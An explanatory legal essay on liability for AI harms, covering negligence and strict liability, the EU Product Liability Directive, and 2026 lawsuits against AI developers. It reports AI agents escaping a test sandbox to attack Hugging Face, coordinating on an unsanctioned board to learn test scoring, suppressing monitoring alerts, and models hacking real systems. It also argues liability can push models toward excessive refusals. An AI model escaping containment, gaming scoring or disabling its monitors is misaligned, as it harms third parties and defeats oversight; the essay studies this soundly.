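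The argument fits the refill agent well. Ten cents a refill is a small price increase, but a $50,000 injury can ruin a patient. Making the company pay for every injury would not make it much more careful, though, because it still would not spend $5.88 million a month on checks that prevent $100,000 of harm.

Weil's argument is more about deterrence. He says negligence law depends on finding a missing precaution, so it is of little use when a dangerous behaviour emerges that current science cannot predict or prevent. Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, similarly writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

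Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil because releasing the system can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid similarly wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In every case he found, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

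This is a good answer for systems that nobody should have released, but it does not help the two patients injured each month by a system worth releasing. Vladeck's argument is strongest in their case.

### How each rule changes what companies do

Economists have long argued that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. A driver who takes a scenic detour exposes more pedestrians to danger, but no court would call the detour negligent. If drivers had to pay for every injury they caused, they would have reason to consider whether the detour was worth the risk.

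A hospital faces a similar choice when it decides which refills to automate. For one group of drugs, the agent might save 5 cents a refill but cause 10 cents of expected harm even with every reasonable precaution. A company that paid for all the harm would stop offering the service for those drugs. Under negligence law it might continue, unless a jury decided that automating those refills was careless in itself.

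The service may also have a benefit that the company cannot charge for. If prompt refills keep some patients out of hospital and save their insurers 20 cents a refill, society is 15 cents better off with the service, but strict liability would still lead the company to withdraw it. This is the core of Ramakrishnan's objection, and he thinks it applies especially to general-purpose models, which help many people in ways that earn their developers nothing. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would make its model refuse questions about doses too often.

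Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers a particular question, because each risky answer would still expose the developer to the same liability. He is probably right about free chatbots, but his objection is weaker for the refill agent, since a hospital that values prompt refills can pay more for them, and health insurers can pay the hospital.

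Ramakrishnan also opposes strict liability for misuse. If a model is good at teaching programming and one of its students becomes a thief, it would be strange to make the developer pay for the thefts. Weil's narrower proposals concern abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could distinguish these from ordinary capabilities. Finding flaws in software, for example, is useful to both attackers and defenders.

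Some disasters would cost more than a developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last column adds what it would expect to lose if it were always liable but could pay no more than $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability |
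|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer's total expected costs are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it chooses the basic programme, which has the lowest total. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if a jury would accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million for the programme and owe no damages.

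Negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, as Ramakrishnan says, but in his own example the incentive is too small. Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme because an extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. But a developer that cares only about money would choose to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, at a total expected cost of $60 million, over spending $200 million on reasonable care. Negligence therefore does better than strict liability here only if juries require less care than they should.

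As a partial solution, Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages for the larger risk when a developer causes a smaller injury that could easily have been part of a disaster, and that developers of dangerous systems be required to carry insurance. This would make the developer pay while it still has money, but courts and insurers would have to put a price on disasters that have never happened.

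Ramakrishnan prefers negligence but is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions. That compromise would compensate the methotrexate patient more reliably than ordinary negligence would, but a patient injured by a plausible mistake would still have to prove carelessness.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 makes clear that the new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old directive still applies to earlier products.

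Article 4 of the directive defines software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news report, notes that under the preamble, developers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. The definition of "manufacturer" also includes a company that develops a product for its own use. An AI laboratory that puts its own model into service internally may therefore be liable to people the model injures, whereas American product liability generally requires a sale or other distribution. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

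A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The patient has to prove the defect, her damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. An error does not always prove a defect. If the refill agent made far fewer mistakes than pharmacists and had every sensible safeguard, the developer could argue that it was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. The patient would answer that it turned a weekly dose of a dangerous drug into a daily one.

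A 2015 judgment under the old directive, *Boston Scientific*, may help her. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators had an unusually high risk of failure, a court could treat every device in the group as defective without proof of a fault in the particular patient's device. By analogy, she could rely on the agent's general tendency to misread imported records and would not have to explain what went wrong with her own order.

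The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a patient who received a million log entries. Defendants can seek evidence from claimants too.

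Article 10 then sets out several presumptions, all of which the developer can try to rebut.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose the evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
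| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine, except that it concerns a defect rather than carelessness. The last row matters most for learned systems. If nobody can explain why the agent read "M" as "morning", that does not help the developer once the patient shows that a defect was likely.

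Developers are also responsible for much of what happens after sale. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. The rule on missing safety updates, described earlier, also covers defects that arise after sale from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent without the developer's authorisation and then put it into service.

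The developer's most important defence, in Article 11, is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the developer controlled it. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the Court of Justice explained that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the industry usually knew. Under the new directive, member states can keep existing rules that deny the defence and can introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies them.

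The defect is the refill agent's tendency to misread abbreviations, which an ordinary test would have revealed. The developer therefore could not use this defence by arguing that nobody could have discovered which token the model would choose on 12 September 2028. The defence would be stronger if no known test could have revealed the defect.

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The methotrexate patient can recover her medical costs and lost wages, but an insurer that paid for thousands of needless refills has no claim of its own, and neither does a company whose database an AI agent deletes. The insurer and the company have to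 rely on contracts or on national liability law, which often requires proof of fault.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The directive would have applied to operators as well as developers. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

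Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook.

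The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

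Van Sparrentak's comparison and Kokalari's answer both miss the main gap, which is that some claimants must still prove fault with evidence the defendant holds. The Product Liability Directive already covers someone injured by a defective charger or AI system. The AI Act sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine them, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. A new law would most help claimants who still have to prove fault, such as businesses with damaged systems and patients whose complaint is about the hospital's monitoring rather than a defect in the software.

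### When records and research become evidence

The more a company finds out about its system's dangers, the more a claimant can use against it. A test report may show that the system can cause a particular injury and that the company knew. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Ramakrishnan worries about this more for AI than for other products because society relies on a few developers to discover what their most advanced models might do.

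A developer that provides a model over the internet can keep a record of who used it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy and the developer has no such record. Victims of a cyberattack would then find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore give developers an incentive to publish weights, even though this is the riskier form of release.

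Strict liability would not solve this. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of causation is even more dangerous to a company that must pay whether or not it was careful, and evidence of serious wrongdoing would still increase damages. Under negligence, careful research can at least help the company's defence. But a company that pays for every injury saves money by finding and fixing dangers, so its incentives depend on whether it expects victims to trace their injuries to it.

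Under the EU's disclosure rule, a developer that refuses to hand over its log faces a presumption of defect, but the rule doesn't help the patient if the developer never kept a log. For high-risk systems, the patient could argue that the AI Act's logging requirement is a mandatory safety rule and that breaking it also creates the presumption. The developer would answer that logs help explain injuries rather than prevent them. That answer is weak in the case of the refill agent, because anyone searching the log weekly would have found the wrong orders before the patient fell ill.

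American law has two models for reducing this problem. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, so a company can repair a product without appearing to admit fault. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain safety analyses that hospitals share with specialised organisations, but not the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect voluntary research into new dangers while leaving logs and required tests available to claimants. A broad privilege would make things worse, because companies could hide ordinary test results by calling them research.

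### Penalties, regulation in advance and the US bills

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or fail to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators. Penalties could also follow if a developer omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and the omission plausibly led to the disaster.

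The penalty for not hiring investigators is the most practical of these, because a court can easily check whether a company hired them. A penalty for failing to disclose harm works only if somebody learns of the harm another way. The rule about a competitor's precautions would give companies a reason to watch each other, but one company's expensive and useless precaution could become a burden on all the others.

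Ramakrishnan thinks such penalties would not be enough, because they come after the harm and cannot deter a company that is already close to bankruptcy. Such a company may even take larger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. He wants the law to require the most advanced developers to investigate their risks, with government officials or independent experts checking their work beforehand. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but changed his mind as dangerous capabilities appeared.

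Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for relying on general law instead. He says legislators have repeatedly overreacted to new technologies, from the printing press to video games. He also argues that regulators cannot gather enough information about a changing industry, that large companies influence the rules, and that complicated procedures make them hard to update. Judges applying old principles, he says, can adjust as cases arrive.

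The delays to the AI Act support his point about slow rules. But judges depend on information from the same companies, and they usually get it after somebody has been hurt. This may be acceptable for the refill agent, because errors are frequent enough for courts and companies to learn from them. It is a poor way to learn about a disaster that could bankrupt the developer the first time it happens. A rule requiring outside experts to inspect tests would also depend on fewer predictions about technology than a detailed list of permitted designs would.

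Several proposals in the US Congress would change who pays. Ramakrishnan says the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when people misuse the models. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent harm such as cyberattacks by rogue agents.

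The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards combining liability with regulation in advance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer. A rule about unintended actions would avoid the argument over whether anyone could have predicted a particular output. A careful developer could still be liable unless the final text allowed proof of reasonable care as a defence.

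## California's suit over the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a break-in by the company's AI agents. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or could have predicted which computers they would attack. OpenAI both built and ran the models, so there was no separate operator to share the blame.

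### The July break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model used only within the company, could attack computer systems. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and from the company's own infrastructure. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities.

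In May, agents used an internal software service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, they compromised that service and caused an outage. Later that month, they escaped the sandbox through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. OpenAI likewise describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

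The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full administrative access to one and reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said the incident did not compromise its own customers' data or interrupt its products.

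It is less clear who noticed first. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. But OpenAI states in its technical report that it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. Both may be true, since a company can notice odd activity on its own network without knowing that the activity has reached someone else's servers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

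### What California alleges

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably and can act destructively, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and the models' unpredictability was a reason for OpenAI to take more care.

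| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | Its models got past their controls and broke into Hugging Face, which it did not intend | The attack was the predictable result of putting growth ahead of safety |
| Safeguards | It had disabled some of them for the tests | It told the public that it tested under strict control and constant oversight, and this was misleading |
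| Warning signs | Agents communicated unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in early July | It ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| Other incidents | It has published a list of incidents | It admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| The investigation | It says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general | It answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages |

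According to Radar Digital, the state counted only 27 publicly disclosed incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts OpenAI's public list at 28. By either count, most of the 80 alleged incidents were not public. But a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, so many of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody.

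OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

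The reply about other laboratories is a weak defence. Hand held in the case of the tugs without working radios that a whole industry can be careless. And if every laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that nobody foresaw it.

### What the state has to prove

California did not plead negligence, so it does not have to prove the five elements that the methotrexate patient would, including a careless act that caused her a loss. Florida did plead negligence in its June complaint over ChatGPT, along with strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

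California's unfair competition law forbids any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on a misleading statement or lost money because of it. Much of the case may therefore depend on whether OpenAI did what it promised. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. If OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring, it could be liable even if reasonable care required less monitoring than it had promised.

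California's SB 53 partly prevents companies from avoiding this kind of claim by promising nothing, because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking another statute can also make a practice "unlawful" under the state's unfair competition law.

The word "unfair" brings the case closest to negligence. California courts have used several tests for unfairness, and one weighs the usefulness of the practice against the gravity of the harm. A judge applying that test would look at much the same facts as one using Hand's formula.

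To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with something the public shares, such as health or safety, and that the interference affects a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is one company, so the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can answer that a risk of future attacks is not yet an interference, and that it has since improved its safeguards.

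The state's best precedent may be *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses. They had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. California similarly alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

The state may still have to prove negligence. In *Melton v. Boustred* (2010), a man advertised a party publicly on MySpace, and strangers attacked some of his guests. The guests sued him for negligence and public nuisance. A California appeal court held that when both claims rest on the same lack of care, the nuisance claim fails if the negligence claim does. OpenAI could argue that California's suit is also about carelessness and that the state should have to prove it. The state would reply that OpenAI deliberately ran models it knew were dangerous.

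The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the practices being challenged, and impose civil penalties. None of this would compensate Hugging Face. Each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The total would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once, or about $88 million if the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took in the attack.

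Misleading statements can cost a company even more. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

### Why earlier incidents matter

Foreseeability would be central if Hugging Face or another victim sued for negligence. Courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it came about was not. That would weaken OpenAI's best argument, which is that nobody had known about the flaw that let the agents out. OpenAI had plainly considered that agents might attack outside systems during a hacking test, because it built a sandbox to prevent that.

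A developer that foresaw a danger may still argue that it reasonably believed it had dealt with the danger. The unexpected messages in May and the outage in early July weaken that defence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In Hand's terms, each sign raised the probability of harm, P, and therefore the precaution the duty required.

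Only some of the 80 incidents can help show what OpenAI should have known before the July attack. An incident in August came too late for that, though it could help the state argue that the danger continues and the court should order changes. A lawyer would have to sort the incidents by date, then ask when a careful company would have discovered each one. OpenAI and others identified some only after the attack, but if a routine search of the logs would have revealed one of these in June, OpenAI should have known about it then.

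### How careful OpenAI was

OpenAI had a good reason for running dangerous tests. A developer cannot sensibly restrict an ability it has never measured, and it cannot measure a model's ability to carry out attacks if the model refuses to try. Disabling refusals can therefore be consistent with reasonable care, but the developer then depends more on its remaining safeguards.

They had still more to do because so many agents were running. Suppose each of 700 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

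1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

OpenAI's agents shared a message board, so if one found a way out, all of them might be able to use it. A careful tester would start with a few agents, keep them apart and add more only as the containment held. It would help OpenAI's defence to prove that it did this. If it was instead shown to have kept running hundreds of agents after the July outage without finding the cause, that would suggest it breached its duty of care.

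The sandbox was a permission limit, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but the agents could reach a shared internal service whose failure let them out. OpenAI concluded in its report that security controls must be independent of one another. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts will all fail together once in a million. If all three depend on the same service, they may fail together once in 100. After the outage, a careful company would probably have disconnected the agents from that service until it understood what had happened. That would have delayed some tests, which is a small burden compared with an attack on another company.

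OpenAI evidently kept detailed records, because it and METR could reconstruct much of what the agents did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. That omission matters to the public, but the larger failure in July was that nobody acted on the warnings in time. A hospital would fail in the same way if its log showed 14 wrong methotrexate orders and nobody read it.

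The most damaging fact on this point is OpenAI's own statement, in its report, that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore already had a suitable precaution but did not apply it to these tests. It would be hard for OpenAI to argue that the guardrails would have distorted the test results, because a monitor can watch an agent without changing how well it performs. California's counterpart to federal Rule 407 would bar evidence of OpenAI's later repairs as proof of negligence, but not evidence that the guardrails already existed.

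Agents must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI must also preserve its evidence. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told the company in early August to keep everything related to the intrusion. A court would be unlikely to accept that any later deletion of logs was routine.

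The agents took 17,600 actions in 60 hours, an average of about 290 an hour. An alarm that stopped them within an hour might have prevented nearly all of these actions, although the attack may not have proceeded at a steady pace. If OpenAI first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, that is strong evidence that its detection was inadequate.

OpenAI's later conduct looks better. It announced the incident, published a long report and identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. According to Headwaters Wire, it also paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. These steps would help OpenAI oppose a severe court order. The state's complaint about evasive answers concerns a separate failure, like the incomplete reports in the Cruise case. SB 53 covers only "critical" incidents, so silence about an incident does not by itself mean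 that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

### A developer with no customer

In the refill case, the developer and the hospital can each point to something the other should have done. Here, OpenAI chose the training, the test, the permissions and the monitoring, and it employed the people who could stop the agents. It was testing whether its models could exploit weaknesses such as flawed software and exposed credentials, so it had good reason to expect them to try. That would weaken any attempt to blame the software's supplier or the people who left the credentials exposed.

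An American product liability claim would be difficult because OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives a company such as Hugging Face no claim. A negligence claim does not require a sale, and OpenAI could not rely on the rule that people need not rescue strangers, because its own agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face would have more trouble if its losses were purely financial, because that could defeat the negligence claim.

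Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities may not fit this case, although keeping hundreds of hacking agents in a sandbox resembles keeping a tiger in a cage. The Restatement's rule concerns physical harm, and it applies only where a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care. The evidence about OpenAI's unused guardrails suggests that reasonable care might have prevented this attack.

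### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

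In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. However, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

A claimant might find carelessness easier to prove against Anthropic than against OpenAI. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier by exploiting an unknown flaw, whereas the misconfiguration in Anthropic's case was an ordinary mistake that someone could have found by checking the connection before each test. The claimant also would not need a theory about how models behave, because a model told to attack a simulated network will predictably attack a real one if that is what it can reach.

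Anthropic could reply that a more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that the targets were real. That is a reason to improve the model, but it does little to justify relying on the model's judgment. Fixing the connection also takes much less work, and it works even if the model misjudges the situation.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the same court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the same unfair competition law as California's suit but does not claim a public nuisance. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cites unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and an attempt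 to hack a university's digital library, both of which news reports attributed to OpenAI's agents. It also cites a false report to the Philadelphia police, which news reports attributed to an Anthropic model.

Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, which this law has required of private claimants since 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count. The nonprofits will therefore need evidence of the resources they spent responding to the developers' conduct.

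Their argument is also much broader than California's. They say that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems and that the developers know it. As evidence, they quote the companies' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

Such warnings show that the developers anticipated danger in general, but they do not show which precaution any developer left out. If the nonprofits are right that no precaution would be enough, then running the systems at all is careless, much as a drug company can be careless for selling a drug that nobody should take. A judge would then have to decide whether the benefits of five companies' work justify its risks, using evidence about harms that range from a false police report to human extinction.

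California's allegations are easier for a court to act on. A judge who accepts them can order OpenAI to monitor its tests, isolate them properly and disclose what goes wrong, and can later check whether it has complied.
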